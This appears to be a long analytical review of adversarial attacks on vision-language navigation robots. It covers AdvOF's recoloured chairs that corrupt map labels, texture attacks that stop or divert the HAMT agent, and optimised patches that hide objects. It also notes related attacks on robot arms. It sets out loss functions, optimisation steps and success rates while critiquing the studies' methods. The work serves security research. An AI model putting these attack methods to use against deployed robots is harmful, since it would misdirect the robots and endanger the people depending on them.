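The chair in the example scores below the sofa only if 0.13f + 0.44(1 − f) is less than 0.30, so f must exceed 0.45. It outscores the real table in a search for a table only if 0.81f + 0.15(1 − f) exceeds 0.60, so f must exceed 0.68. A pattern that works from a single direction would achieve neither. At least with these scores, the pattern must work in more views to send the robot to the chair than to keep the robot away from it.

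Every pixel counts equally in the average, so close views have more influence. A chair photographed from 1 metre covers about four times as many pixels as it does from 2 metres. Close, unobstructed views therefore matter most to an attacker, and AdvOF gives them extra weight.

### How the method computes the new surface

AdvOF first finds an object, such as a chair, in the robot's recordings. The VLM LLaVA checks which pictures contain a chair, a detector called Grounding DINO draws a box around it, and the segmentation model SAM traces its outline. The depth data turn these outlines into points in the room. A clustering program then groups nearby points, so that six chairs around a table become six separate objects, and the method picks one of them at random. When Xie and colleagues left out the 3D step and used SAM's outlines directly, the positions were too disordered to show where the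 object stood.

The method then assigns a change δ to each point of the object and projects the altered points into every recorded picture that shows it. All the views share the same δ, so a change that helps the attack from the front is also present from the side. No value may change by more than 32/255, or about 12.5% of the brightness range, which is twice the limit in most of the attacks on commercial models described above. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, people often recognised pictures with half this change, so many people would probably notice the pattern on a plain chair, though they might assume it was just unusual upholstery.

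To choose δ, the method minimises a sum of two losses:

L₃D(O + δ, O) + average over views v of w_v · L₂D(v)

O is the original object and w_v is the weight of a view. The first loss keeps the altered object similar to the original. It adds the squared colour differences to the Chamfer distance, which measures how far each point of one version is from the nearest point of the other. The Chamfer distance is zero if only the colours change, so either the method can also move points, which would change the object's shape, or this part of the loss has no effect. An attacker could paint an existing chair to change its colours but would have to rebuild it to change its shape. Xie and colleagues mention both painting and 3D printing as ways to make the object.

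The second loss draws the object's features towards the wrong label:

L₂D(v) = −cos(a, g) − α · cos(a, t) − β · cos(b′, b)

Here a is the VLM's features of the altered object in view v, g is the features of a real table in a reference picture, and t is the embedding of the phrase "table". The last term compares the features of the background after the change, b′, with those before it, b. The three similarities have minus signs in the loss, so the method tries to raise them by minimising it. The weights are α = 0.5 and β = 0.01.

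The features move away from "chair" because they move towards "table"; the formula has no term that explicitly pushes them away. A second version of the attack only has to stop the VLM from recognising the chair, so it minimises the features' similarity to the chair's original features and to the word "chair", and keeps the background term.

The loss needs a separate term for the background, even though the method changes no pixels there, because a VLM's encoder combines information from across the picture. A new pattern on the chair can therefore alter the features of the wall behind it. Xie and colleagues saw the background's labels change when they optimised the chair alone. However, the term has little weight. A cosine ranges from −1 to 1, so the background can change the loss by at most 0.02, compared with 2 for the similarity to the reference table. If the attack doesn't affect other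 objects, that is probably largely because all the changed pixels lie on the chair.

The printed formulas also seem to omit a step. They flatten the whole object's features into one long list, which cannot be compared directly with the much shorter embedding of a phrase. The program presumably averages the features before the comparison.

### Merging the views

The weight of a view depends on how confidently the detector finds the object in it and how many pixels the object covers:

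w_v ∝ score_v + N_v / N

N_v is the object's pixel count in the view, and N is presumably the total over all views. Suppose that three views, ordered from closest to most distant, have detection scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and contain 60%, 30% and 10% of the object's pixels. Adding each view's score to its share of the pixels gives 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and dividing these by their total of 3 gives weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The closest view therefore has two and a half times the weight of the most distant one.

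AdvOF adjusts the surface for one view at a time and runs two checks to make sure each adjustment does not undo the work on the previous view. If the pattern, as it appears in the previous view, has changed by a mean squared difference of 0.01 or more, AdvOF rejects the adjustment, lowers the current view's weight and tries again. If the previous view's loss has changed by 0.05 or more, it rejects the adjustment and tries again with a smaller limit on the size of the change. After a set number of failed attempts, it gives up on the current view.

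The first check is fairly lenient. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mean squared difference of 0.01 is a typical change of 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, and the pattern can differ from the original surface by at most 32 steps. The second check probably does more to keep the attack working from earlier angles. Both compare only neighbouring views, so they don't guarantee that a pattern adjusted for the back of the chair still works from the front. Whether it does depends on how much surface the two views share and on repeated passes of the optimisation.

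### What the tests measured

The tests used the Habitat simulator with buildings from Matterport3D and HM3D. For each agent and dataset, Xie and colleagues chose 20 scenes at random, 10 objects in each scene and 10 instructions for each object, for a total of 2,000 combinations. They measured SR (with a limit of 1 metre from the target), SPL and key point accuracy, which is the percentage of correct decisions at the intermediate goals of an instruction.

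The effective sample is smaller than 2,000 episodes because the ten instructions for each object depend on the same altered surface, so their results are related. For a success rate of 50%, 2,000 independent episodes would give a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If the instructions for each object always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 200 independent results, and the margin would be about 7 points. The true margin is probably between the two, although results for objects in the same building may be related too.

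AdvOF optimises an object's surface against the VLM's features without testing it on the navigation episodes. This avoids the repeated-trial problem and makes the results more trustworthy.

Xie and colleagues used a second set of episodes, in which no goal was an altered object, to measure side effects. If a robot looking for the sink also fails after someone has repainted the chair, the attack is less selective than its designers intended. To test the perception module separately, they took 20 pictures of each altered object from new directions and recorded how often the VLM labelled the object correctly and how often the attack misled the VLM.

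The researchers compared AdvOF with four older attacks. MF adds noise to the whole picture, and AdvCLIP adds a patch computed separately for each view. The other two, ST and TT3D, work in 3D. ST uses the robot's earlier routes to decide how to alter objects, while TT3D reconstructs an object and alters it so that the attack carries over to other models. The researchers used AdvOF's method of locating the object for both 3D attacks and otherwise followed each attack's original procedure.

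### How much navigation suffered

Xie and colleagues report that AdvOF disrupted navigation to the altered objects more than any of the four older attacks and interfered less with navigation to other goals. The paper's web edition lost its results tables in the conversion from LaTeX, including the SR, SPL and key point accuracy of every agent for attacked and untouched objects, and the perception module's accuracy and attack success rate. The remaining text ranks the attacks but does not give the number of additional episodes that failed because of AdvOF, so the seriousness of the threat to a working robot is unclear from the text.

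The paper illustrates the differences with a chair, which the VLM initially identified correctly with a confidence of 0.44. MF's noise lowered this only to 0.41, which in the three-cell example would still send the robot to the right place. AdvCLIP's patch lowered it to 0.13, below the sofa's. AdvOF made the VLM identify the chair as a table with a confidence of 0.81. If the confidences of all labels add up to 1, as they usually do, "chair" kept at most 0.19.

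An attack that produces low confidence in one picture may not spoil a map. AdvCLIP computes a different patch for each view, but a real chair has only one surface, so nobody could apply all the patches at once. In the test with new viewing directions, neither AdvCLIP nor MF misled the VLM. MF also made navigation to unaltered objects considerably worse, as expected from noise that covers the whole picture.

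The comparison with the 3D attacks is less clear-cut. ST worked when the robot took routes similar to those the attack had used, but poorly when an instruction led it elsewhere. TT3D was stronger. Both also affected the labels of nearby objects. But their designers developed both attacks against conventional vision networks, and an attack tuned to a VLM should have an advantage against one. The four comparisons also leave out the simplest control, a chair recoloured at random within the same limit or given an ordinary coat of paint. A VLM may recognise an unusually coloured chair less well even when nobody has optimised the colours, and only such a control could show how much the optimisation adds.

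The attack's effect also depended on where the altered object came in the instruction. When it was the first of several goals, the robot often failed at the later ones too, whereas altering the last goal mostly affected only that goal. Xie and colleagues explain that the robot ends up in a different part of the building, where it is less likely to find the remaining objects. This makes sense for a robot that searches as it goes. A robot with a finished map can look up the next landmark from anywhere, so an early mistake should lead to a detour more often than to failure on the remaining goals.

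Mislabelling could also cause VLMaps to miss obstacles, an effect the tests did not measure. The system counts a map cell as an obstacle only if the depth data show something there and the cell's label is on a list of object types that block the robot. If someone repaints a table so that its cells match "rug", a ground robot's planner may treat the space as free even though the depth camera recorded a table. A robot that also avoids whatever its sensors detect directly would have some protection against this. SR, SPL and key point accuracy do not record collisions, so they would reveal this danger only if a collision stopped the robot from reaching its goal.

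### Transfer to other encoders, buildings and agents

Xie and colleagues first tested transfer between two versions of LSeg, built on the vision transformer ViT-L/16 and on ResNet101, and between two versions of CLIP. Moving the attack from one version to the other reduced its performance by at most 25.0%. It is unclear whether this is a relative decline, which would lower an attack success rate of 80% to 60%, or a loss of percentage points, which would lower it to 55%.

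Either way, the attack transferred better than one might expect between two networks as different as a transformer and a ResNet. This is probably because LSeg trains its image encoder to map pixels into CLIP's feature space, so a pattern that one version of LSeg classifies as a table is aimed at much the same features in the other.

The decline was at most 7.9% when the researchers moved the same altered objects to a different scene dataset. They point out that changing the dataset amounts to changing the views of the same object. This supports the claim that the surface works from many angles, but it does not show that a pattern computed for one chair would work on another chair in another building.

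The attack became much weaker when transferred between agents with different VLMs, the test closest to a realistic black-box attack. Xie and colleagues say it still performed about as well as the older 2D attacks did with full access to the target's VLM. That is a modest standard, since the paper describes the effect of those attacks on navigation as limited. The weaker transfer does little to protect robots that run public models such as CLIP and LSeg, because anyone can download the weights.

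### No one repainted a real chair

Xie and colleagues describe an attacker who enters a building, collects data about it and then paints or replaces an object. In their experiments, they replaced the object's colour and depth data in the robot's recordings and rebuilt the map from the altered data, without having a robot film a painted object. They therefore tested an attacker who can edit the robot's recordings but only makes the object look like something it could plausibly look like from every side.

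This restriction makes the study more relevant to physical attacks than one that alters each picture separately. But the procedure probably overstates how well the attack works, because the map appears to use the same recorded views for which AdvOF optimised the surface. A robot that made its own recording after the repainting would see the chair from other distances and angles. The 20 new pictures of each object address this problem for the perception module, but they do not show whether a map built entirely from new views would still send the robot to the wrong cell.

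Paint would also behave differently from numbers added to a recording. A change of 32 brightness steps in the data stays the same size in any lighting, but the contrast of a painted pattern shrinks in a dim room and may disappear under a reflection. The recordings contain no points for surfaces the camera never captured, such as the back of a chair against a wall, so the attacker would have to guess what to paint there. The paint or printer may also not reproduce the computed colours accurately. The researchers darkened and distorted the altered pictures and added noise to them, and report that the attack still largely worked, but these software changes reproduce only some of the differences.

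A more convincing test could first apply the new colours to the chair's 3D model in the simulator and have the robot record the whole building again. The paint would still be ideal, but the robot would choose its own views. The next step would be to paint a real chair, place it in a real room, and measure how much of the effect remains.

To fool a robot that uses a stored map, the attacker also has to repaint the object before the robot records the room or updates its map. Repainting a chair doesn't change a map the robot has already built, so the robot still looks up the old features and drives to the old coordinates. Robots like CoW and ORION, which search with their cameras while they move, are vulnerable as soon as the object is repainted.

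## Furniture with altered surfaces that stops or diverts an agent

AdvOF puts a wrong label into a robot's map, but a trained agent such as HAMT chooses its moves directly from words and pictures, without using labels. An attacker therefore has to find colours that change the agent's moves. In a study published at the computer vision conference WACV in 2025, Yang and colleagues recoloured sofas, tables and other furniture in the Matterport3D buildings so that HAMT either stopped beside them or left along a route the researchers had chosen. With R2R's short instructions, the agent stopped in about three out of four episodes but reached the attacker's destination in only about one in five.

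### How HAMT scores its options

For each of the 36 pictures in a panorama, HAMT combines an embedding with the direction the picture faces and a mark that shows whether the agent can walk that way. Further layers relate these to the instruction and the remembered route, and a small network gives each option i, including stopping, a score sᵢ. HAMT converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

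Suppose the scores are 3.0 for the hallway, 1.0 for the bedroom and 0.5 for stopping. The probabilities are then 82%, 11% and 7%, and the agent takes the hallway. If a pattern on a nearby sofa raises the score for stopping to 3.5, stopping becomes the most likely option at 59%, and the episode ends. The pattern doesn't have to make the sofa look like anything in particular.

The sofa's effect on later moves depends on HAMT's memory. Chen and colleagues designed it to store each earlier panorama as a single embedding, which combines an average over the 36 pictures with the picture the agent was facing. A sofa the agent passed without facing therefore contributes only to the average, which probably makes it harder for an attacker to control moves after the sofa is out of sight.

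### Carrying the error back to the sofa

To recolour the sofa, the attacker needs to know how a small change at each point on its surface would affect the agent's choice. With HAMT's weights, a program can compute the gradient of the scores with respect to the camera picture's pixels. The program cannot extend that gradient to the sofa's surface through an ordinary simulator, which draws the 3D scene without computing how the picture would change if the scene did.

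A differentiable renderer computes both an image of a scene and the gradients, which describe how each pixel would change if the scene changed slightly. Yang and colleagues used PyTorch3D, a software library that Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues (2020) describe in *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D*. PyTorch3D represents a building as a mesh of small triangles. One part of the renderer finds the triangles that lie behind each pixel, and another computes the pixel's colour from their colours and the lighting. The main difficulty comes from changes in shape, because a triangle that moves slightly and covers another can make a pixel jump to a new colour, which gives no useful gradient. PyTorch3D smooths this change by blending several triangles. An attacker who only changes colours largely avoids the problem, because each pixel is then a fixed mixture of points on the texture, the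 flat image that holds the surface colours.

For example, let a pixel's brightness be 0.7a + 0.3b, where a and b are the brightnesses of two points on the sofa's texture. If brightening the pixel by 0.01 would lower the attacker's loss by 0.02, the gradient at the pixel is −2. The gradient is then 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4 for a and 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6 for b, so the attacker should brighten both points. Suppose the first point also appears in a picture from the next viewpoint, where its gradient is +0.5. Its total gradient is then −0.9, so brightening it still lowers the total loss, but by less. The renderer combines the gradients from different views in this way, so the attacker can find one set of colours for the sofa that accounts for all of them.

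One round of the attack has five steps:

1. The program places the agent at a viewpoint near the sofa, with an instruction and the memory of a route that leads there.
2. The renderer draws the sofa in its current colours.
3. HAMT computes a probability for each option, and the program compares these with the moves the attacker wants.
4. The program carries the gradient of the error back through HAMT and the renderer to the texture.
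5. It discards the gradient for everything except the sofa and adjusts the sofa's colours slightly.

HAMT's weights stayed the same throughout. Yang and colleagues ran 300 rounds for each R2R attack and 600 for each RxR attack, with 16 episodes per round. Each colour value could change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 of 255 brightness steps. This limit is more than twice AdvOF's, so most people would probably notice something odd about the sofa.

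### The loss over the attacker's route

For one episode, the loss is

ℓ(T) = − Σₜ ln π(aₜ | I, rₜ, oₜ)

T is the texture, aₜ is the action the attacker wants at decision t, and π is the probability HAMT assigns to that action. I is the user's instruction, rₜ is the route so far, and oₜ is the set of panoramas along that route, including the current one. The sum starts at the viewpoint near the sofa and ends at the attacker's destination, where the wanted action is to stop. If the attacker only wants the agent to stop by the sofa, the sum has one term.

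Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a lower loss means a higher probability for the whole route. If HAMT assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to three wanted actions, the loss is 1.02 and the probability of all three is 0.36. The gradient of −ln p is −1/p, which is largest in magnitude when p is small, so the optimisation gives the most weight to the least likely action.

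The route rₜ in the formula always follows the attacker's plan, even where HAMT would have left it, so the optimisation never includes the views an agent gets after a wrong turn. In the tests, the agent moved on its own, and after one unplanned move it could be looking at the sofa from a position the optimisation had not covered.

### Why one instruction is not enough

The attacker doesn't know what the next user will ask for or how the robot will approach the sofa. Since HAMT's choice depends on both, colours optimised for one episode might not work in others. Yang and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over several episodes that passed the same viewpoint.

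For R2R, 273 attacks were optimised on 1,735 episodes, only about six per attack, and another 577 episodes were used to choose among saved versions of the textures. Even so, in a smaller test of 147 attacks, using more instructions per route made the attacks succeed more often. With the same number of optimisation rounds each time, the agent reached the attacker's destination in 12.9% of cases with one instruction per route, 17.7% with two and 19.0% with three.

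Optimising an attack on episodes that enter the viewpoint from a wider range of directions may also make it more effective. Attacks optimised this way did better, but the overall test of this factor was not statistically significant (p = 0.081).

### A test that suits the attacker

Yang and colleagues started with R2R val-seen, which has new instructions in buildings where HAMT had trained. On each route, they looked for a viewpoint where a chair, cabinet, table, plant, sofa or TV monitor filled at least 40% of one of the 36 pictures. At least five of R2R's training episodes also had to pass through that viewpoint. If several viewpoints qualified, they took the one with the most prominent object. They then chose an attacker's destination at least 3 metres from the user's and used the shortest path to it.

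This gave 273 test instances on R2R, covering 68 objects in 39 buildings. The researchers repeated the procedure on RxR for 254 instances but used only 20 objects in 9 buildings to save computing time. They optimised a separate texture for each instance, which took an average of 40 minutes on one graphics processor for R2R and 90 minutes for RxR.

The computing time would hardly deter an attacker, but the access required might. The attacker needs HAMT's weights, a textured 3D model of the building and a set of plausible instructions that lead past the object. The simulator also makes the attack easier because it restricts the agent to fixed viewpoints, so the attacker knows exactly where the agent will take its pictures.

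In each test, the researchers led the agent along the correct route to the viewpoint near the altered object and then let it choose its own moves. The results therefore show how the agent behaves near the object, but not how often a robot would come near it.

The researchers did not use the test episodes in the optimisation. They excluded any training episode that approached the viewpoint by the same route as the test episode, and they chose the final texture using other episodes. They tested each texture only once on its test episode, so the repeated-trial problem does not affect the results.

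### Removing the effect of the renderer

HAMT was trained on photographs, but the attack needs rendered images. The renderings had lower quality, especially for thin or reflective objects, and the researchers simplified the 3D models further to save memory. Switching to these renderings alone lowered HAMT's success rate by about six points on each dataset. Its nDTW score, which measures how closely the agent follows a reference route, also fell by about six points.

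Yang and colleagues therefore compared rendered scenes containing the altered object with rendered scenes containing the original. Poor rendering affects both equally, so subtracting one result from the other cancels its effect.

The comparison doesn't rule out that poor pictures make an agent easier to mislead. If blurred surroundings narrow the gap between HAMT's two highest-scoring options, a smaller change in the scores caused by the sofa is enough to reverse their order. Only a test with real pictures of a recoloured object could settle this.

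### Stopping is easier than steering

The first row of this table comes from attacks designed to stop the agent near the object, and the others come from attacks designed to lead it along a route:

| Outcome | R2R, original | R2R, altered | RxR, original | RxR, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops immediately at the viewpoint | 0.98% | 75.98% | 14.17% | 25.20% |
| Stops at the attacker's destination | 3.66% | 21.61% | 5.51% | 20.47% |
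| Reaches the attacker's destination at any point | 11.36% | 38.46% | 35.43% | 78.74% |
| Stops at the user's destination | 82.42% | 53.85% | 59.06% | 25.59% |

On R2R, the agent stopped immediately in 155 of 204 episodes with the altered object, compared with 2 of 204 with the original. Yang and colleagues excluded episodes that were due to end at the viewpoint anyway. They suggest that such objects could create no-go zones, where a robot stops regardless of its instructions.

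Steering was much less reliable. The agent ended at the attacker's destination in 59 of 273 R2R episodes, compared with 10 when the object was unaltered. Some of those 10 may be due to the scoring, which counts a stop within 3 metres of a destination as a success. The user's and attacker's destinations can be as little as 3 metres apart, so one stopping place can count for both.

A route is harder to control than a single action because it takes several decisions in a row. If an altered sofa had a 70% chance of producing each action the attacker wants, and the results were independent, it would produce four in a row only 24% of the time. The agent also gets further from the sofa with each move.

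Most of the difficulty in diverting an agent lies in finding colours that control its whole route, rather than in making those colours work with new instructions. Even on the R2R episodes used in the optimisation, the agent reached the attacker's destination only 30% of the time, whereas attacks designed to stop the agent worked on 98% of the episodes used to optimise them.

The attacks meant to divert the agent also made it much less likely to reach the user's destination. On R2R, the number of episodes that ended there fell from 225 to 147, so at least 78 of the 225 successes became failures. That is an attack success rate of at least 35% by the usual definition. On RxR, successes fell from 150 to 65, for a rate of at least 57%.

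Like Xie and colleagues, Yang and colleagues did not test furniture with random colours, so some of the drop in success may come from the object's odd appearance. This is less of a concern for the other outcomes, because there is no particular reason to expect random colours to lead the agent to the attacker's destination or to stop it in three quarters of R2R episodes.

The RxR sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because its 254 instances share 20 objects. If the instances were independent, the 95% margin of error for the 20.47% arrival rate would be about 5 percentage points. If instances with the same object always had the same result, it would be about 18 percentage points. The true margin is probably between the two, because each instance had its own texture but those with the same object may have shared a route.

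### Why the agent kept walking on RxR

The attack designed to stop the agent raised the rate of immediate stops by only 11 points on RxR, compared with 75 on R2R. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the routes HAMT had trained on, which averaged about 10.5 steps in RxR and 6.1 in R2R. The attack usually required the agent to stop between steps 4 and 6, when an RxR route is often only half finished.

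The results for diverted routes also point to the stop decision. On RxR, the agent came within range of the attacker's destination in 79% of episodes but stopped there in only 20%. Long routes pass many places, so the agent came within range in 35% of episodes even without the attack, but the 43-point increase is still larger than on R2R.

However, an earlier study of HAMT casts some doubt on route length as the explanation. In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) cut RxR instructions short at various points, led HAMT to the place where the shortened text ended, and measured the probability that it would stop. The average was 0.65 when the text just ended and 0.72 when it included an explicit instruction to stop. The probability hardly changed with the length of the route, so HAMT was quite likely to stop after a few steps if the instruction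 ended there.

In the attack, the instruction still has several steps left when the agent reaches the altered object. RxR's instructions are much longer than R2R's, and *Room-Across-Room* encouraged annotators to mention more of the objects they could see. The remaining text may keep the agent moving, rather than a general tendency to take long routes. An experiment could separate these two explanations by placing the altered object at the same step of the route while varying how much of the instruction remains. Yang and colleagues mention the richer instructions as another possible reason.

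### What made the attack stronger

The number of viewpoints used in the optimisation had the greatest effect of the settings that Yang and colleagues varied. They tested these settings on 147 of the R2R instances:

| Setting changed | Arrival at the attacker's destination |
|---|---|
| Object rendered from 1, 2 or 3 viewpoints | 4.1%, 12.3%, 19.0% |
| Colour change limited to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 | 16.3%, 19.0%, 22.4% |
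| 300, 600 or 900 rounds of optimisation | 19.0%, 26.5%, 26.5% |

With one viewpoint, the attack did hardly better than no attack, which led the agent to the attacker's destination in 3.7% of episodes in the full test. This suggests that colours optimised for one viewpoint work poorly even from the next one. The main experiment used three viewpoints, the one near the object and the next two on the attacker's route, because memory limits prevented the researchers from using more. A robot that can stop anywhere in a room would see the sofa from many more positions, so an attacker would probably need far more views to get the same effect.

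Raising the limit on colour changes from 0.1 to 0.5 mattered much less, increasing successful attacks from 24 to 33 out of 147. An attacker could therefore keep most of the effect with a fainter pattern, although a change of 0.1 is still about 25 brightness steps. Doubling the number of rounds helped more, so with more computing time the method would probably do better than it did in the main results.

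To find out which objects worked best, the researchers used a statistical model that accounted for repeated use of the same object. They measured how closely the agent followed the attacker's route using nDTW, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score under attack rose by 0.59 for each additional percentage point of the relevant picture that the object filled at the starting viewpoint, and by 1.50 for each additional point of average coverage along the attacker's route. If the relationship stayed linear, an object that filled an average of 20% of the pictures along the route instead of 10% would raise the score by about 15 points. Sofas and tables were especially effective, probably in part because they are large.

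Mentioning the altered object in the instruction had no significant effect on how easily the agent was misled (p = 0.467). This fits the 2023 study, in which Yang, Majumdar and Lee told HAMT to walk towards particular objects and found only a modest effect on its choices. If HAMT makes little use of the word "sofa", altering a sofa named in the instruction should mislead it about as often as altering an object the instruction doesn't mention. A larger sample might still reveal a small effect.

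An attacker may therefore be able to use any large piece of furniture that the robot passes at close range, even if it isn't a landmark. If the robot uses a map like VLMaps, however, a repainted chair causes trouble mainly when someone asks for a chair or for the object it now resembles.

### Are such colours realistic?

In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li (2025) objects that robots are unlikely to encounter such artificial textures in ordinary homes, so errors caused by them have little practical relevance. This is a good reason not to treat the results as an estimate of how often HAMT would fail by accident. The objection is less convincing for deliberate attacks, because the attacker puts the texture there. Such an attack would still depend on whether the building's occupants tolerate the sofa and whether its colours survive printing, and Yang and colleagues tested neither.

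### Extensions to other robots

Attacks that use the texture of objects predate this study. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) altered objects in the views that most influenced agents exploring a simulated building to answer a question about it. Yang and colleagues point out that this earlier attack targeted the agent's answer rather than its route. The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) still described research on attacks against navigation agents as relatively limited.

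More recent work has applied the method to robot arms. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) attacked a trained policy that uses a wrist-mounted camera to guide a gripper towards a can of soup. They recoloured a nearby mustard bottle. In the main simulated test, the gripper missed the can in 81.8% of episodes and went to the bottle instead in 80.4%.

Steering succeeded far more often here than in Yang and colleagues' study, but the task was easier. The attacker's destination was the altered object itself, so the bottle stayed in view and grew larger as the gripper approached. Yang and colleagues had to direct HAMT to places from which the sofa might not be visible.

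Lee and colleagues also optimised the bottle's colours simply to make the gripper's movements wrong, without giving it a new target. The gripper missed the can in only 15.2% of episodes. They explain that the disturbance pushed the bottle out of view, after which the policy recovered. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a robot may therefore do better by leading it somewhere specific. Stopping HAMT prevents recovery because the episode ends before the agent gets another view.

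The same study shows that disruption transfers better than control. Lee and colleagues optimised the bottle against a policy built on the image network ResNet18 and then tested it on policies with other networks:

| Image network of the policy | Misses the can | Goes to the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (used for the attack) | 81.1% | 79.1% |
| ResNet34 | 78.3% | 71.2% |
| VGG16 | 70.1% | 59.7% |
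| Inception-v3 | 70.3% | 56.7% |

With the two least similar networks, the gripper still missed the can in about 70% of episodes, but the share of episodes in which it went to the bottle fell by about 20 percentage points. These policies all had the same task and took no instructions, so the figures are weak evidence about transfer between navigation agents as different as HAMT and MapGPT.

Lee and colleagues also changed the method in ways that could strengthen attacks on navigation agents. They let the policy move the gripper during the optimisation, so the attack covered the views the robot reached as the colours changed. They started with distant views, where only broad patterns are visible, and moved on to close ones. With this ordering, the gripper went to the bottle in 80.4% of episodes, compared with 73.7% when they sampled all distances equally. Their printed objects diverted a real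 robot arm in at least half of the trials in the basic setup.

A differentiable renderer drew the bottle because the ordinary simulator could not compute gradients, and the simulator drew the rest of the scene. *Tex3D* (2026) uses the same division to attack vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Rendering only one object this way should take less memory than rendering its surroundings too, so an attacker targeting HAMT might be able to optimise a sofa's surface over more than three viewpoints.

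None of these studies repeats the experiment on a prompted navigation agent. With an open model such as Qwen3-VL, an attacker could in principle backpropagate from the letter of the chosen direction to the sofa's colours. But an agent like MapGPT writes its reasoning and a plan before it gives the letter, and that text can vary between runs. The attacker would have to optimise the colours over many possible texts as well as many instructions and views.

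## Patches on household objects, and the step from simulation to print

An attacker can stick a printed patch on a television in seconds, whereas recolouring a whole sofa means painting it or replacing its covers. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), a different group from HAMT's designers, computed partly transparent patches that hide an object from a robot searching for it. In simulation, the patches lowered the agent's average success rate from 94.85% to 72.46%. The researchers never printed the patches, and the agent recognised objects with an ordinary image network rather than a VLM.

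The idea of altering objects to mislead an agent that moves around them goes back to *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*. Its agents walk through a simulated house to answer questions such as which room a chessboard is in. The method finds the three recent views that contributed most to the agent's answer and recolours the objects in them, because a nearby sofa can be a better clue to the room than the chessboard. The attack reduced the share of correct answers from 50.23% to 6.17% when the agent started 10 steps from the target, and from 39.94% to 3.42% when it started 50 steps away. The attack weakened when the simulator's own renderer drew the same altered objects slightly differently. A real camera would change the picture much more, and the paper leaves that test to future work.

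### An agent with an ordinary object detector

Chen and colleagues attacked a version of PEANUT, an object-goal navigation system. Its perception module is Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines objects in a picture and labels each one with a category from a fixed list. PEANUT builds a map from these labels, predicts where the target is likely to be, and drives to the target once it appears on the map. If the target is a television and Mask R-CNN misses it, the television never enters the map and the agent keeps searching.

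A robot like CoW, which finds objects with CLIP while exploring, could fail in the same way. But the patches exploit the weights of Mask R-CNN, which was not trained to match images with text. The study therefore shows how a missed object harms navigation but does not test whether a patch can make a VLM miss the object.

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) uses simulated robot arms to test attacks on vision-language-action models, which developers create by training a VLM further. The attacker computes the patch using only the original VLM. Under two versions of this attack, a model called OpenVLA completed on average 35.5% and 41.4% of its tasks, while random or blank patches did much less harm. A navigation policy trained from a public VLM would probably inherit weaknesses in the same way. On long tasks, however, the optimised patches added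 relatively little to the effect of a random one, because such tasks fail for many other reasons. The same may be true of long navigation episodes.

### Choosing the views

A patch has to work from wherever the robot first sees the object. The method of Chen and colleagues places virtual cameras in circles around the object, all pointing at it:

pᵢ(r) = (c_x + r · cos(2πi/N), c_y, c_z + r · sin(2πi/N))

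Here c is the object's centre, r is the radius of the circle, and N is the number of cameras on it. The method uses several radii to cover different distances from the object. It then keeps only the views in which Mask R-CNN detects the object with enough confidence, because there is nothing to suppress in the others.

Every camera is at the same height, c_y, level with the object's centre. A robot's camera stays at its own height and looks down on a toilet or a low chair, especially from close up, and the formula leaves out those angles.

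For each view, a differentiable renderer carries the gradient back to the patch, as in the attack on HAMT. The program adjusts the patch to increase Mask R-CNN's loss:

L = 0.7 · L_category + 0.1 · L_box + 0.1 · L_proposal + 0.1 · L_position

The first two terms measure errors in the object's category and in the box around it. The other terms measure errors at an earlier stage, where the network proposes areas that may contain an object. The category term has the most weight, which makes sense because a slightly misplaced box would still put the television on the map.

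In a test on a television, Chen and colleagues used 20 views for the optimisation and say they tested on 100 others:

| Condition | Views in which the television goes undetected |
|---|---|
| No patch | 19.01% |
| Patch with a random texture | 29.75% |
| Patch optimised for one view | 74.38% |
| Recolouring of the whole object (the 2020 method) | 85.12% |
| Patch optimised for 20 views | 89.26% |
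| The same patch with optimised opacity | 98.35% |

The paper calls these figures attack success rates even for an untouched television, which has a rate of 19%. Hiding an object is easier than controlling a route. The patch optimised for a single view already does well, whereas the sofa attack on HAMT hardly worked with one viewpoint.

These percentages all match fractions of 121. They cannot come from 100 views, which would give whole numbers, so the test probably included the 20 views used in the optimisation. Including them makes little difference to the result for the best patch. Even if that patch worked in all 20, the television would have gone undetected in 98% of the other views.

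### Texture first, then opacity

When a patch is partly transparent, the camera records a mixture of its colour p and the colour b of the surface behind it:

m = α · p + (1 − α) · b

The opacity α runs from 0 for an invisible patch to 1 for a solid one. Chen and colleagues first optimise the texture at uniform opacity, then fix the texture and adjust the opacity point by point. They expected optimising both at once to create conflicts early on and produce conspicuous patches.

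They also measured how often the television went undetected at different fixed opacities:

| Opacity | Random texture | Optimised texture |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.79% | 22.31% |
| 40% | 21.49% | 71.90% |
| 60% | 15.70% | 90.91% |
| 80% | 29.75% | 87.60% |

At 20%, the patch was nearly invisible and had no clear effect, although it could change a pixel by up to 51 of 255 brightness steps. That is more than AdvOF's limit of 32, but AdvOF changes the whole object. Most of the gain came between 20% and 60%, and the researchers started the second stage at 60%. The results for random textures vary without a pattern, so differences of a few points in this test mean little.

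It is unclear why the second stage should make a patch harder to notice, since it uses the same loss as the first and nothing in the published formulas rewards transparency. The paper's pictures show a less obvious patch, but Chen and colleagues leave tests with human observers to future work. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of attacks on vision-language-action models, uses an image generator to make natural-looking patches instead of transparent ones.

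### Why the agent still found most objects

The navigation tests took place in Habitat with buildings from HM3D. For each of six objects, the researchers chose one building at random and placed the patch by hand. They compared it with the 2020 recolouring method:

| Target | Success rate, no attack | Recoloured | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV monitor | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Plant | 93.75% | 37.50% | 62.50% |
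| Bed | 94.11% | 94.11% | 94.11% |
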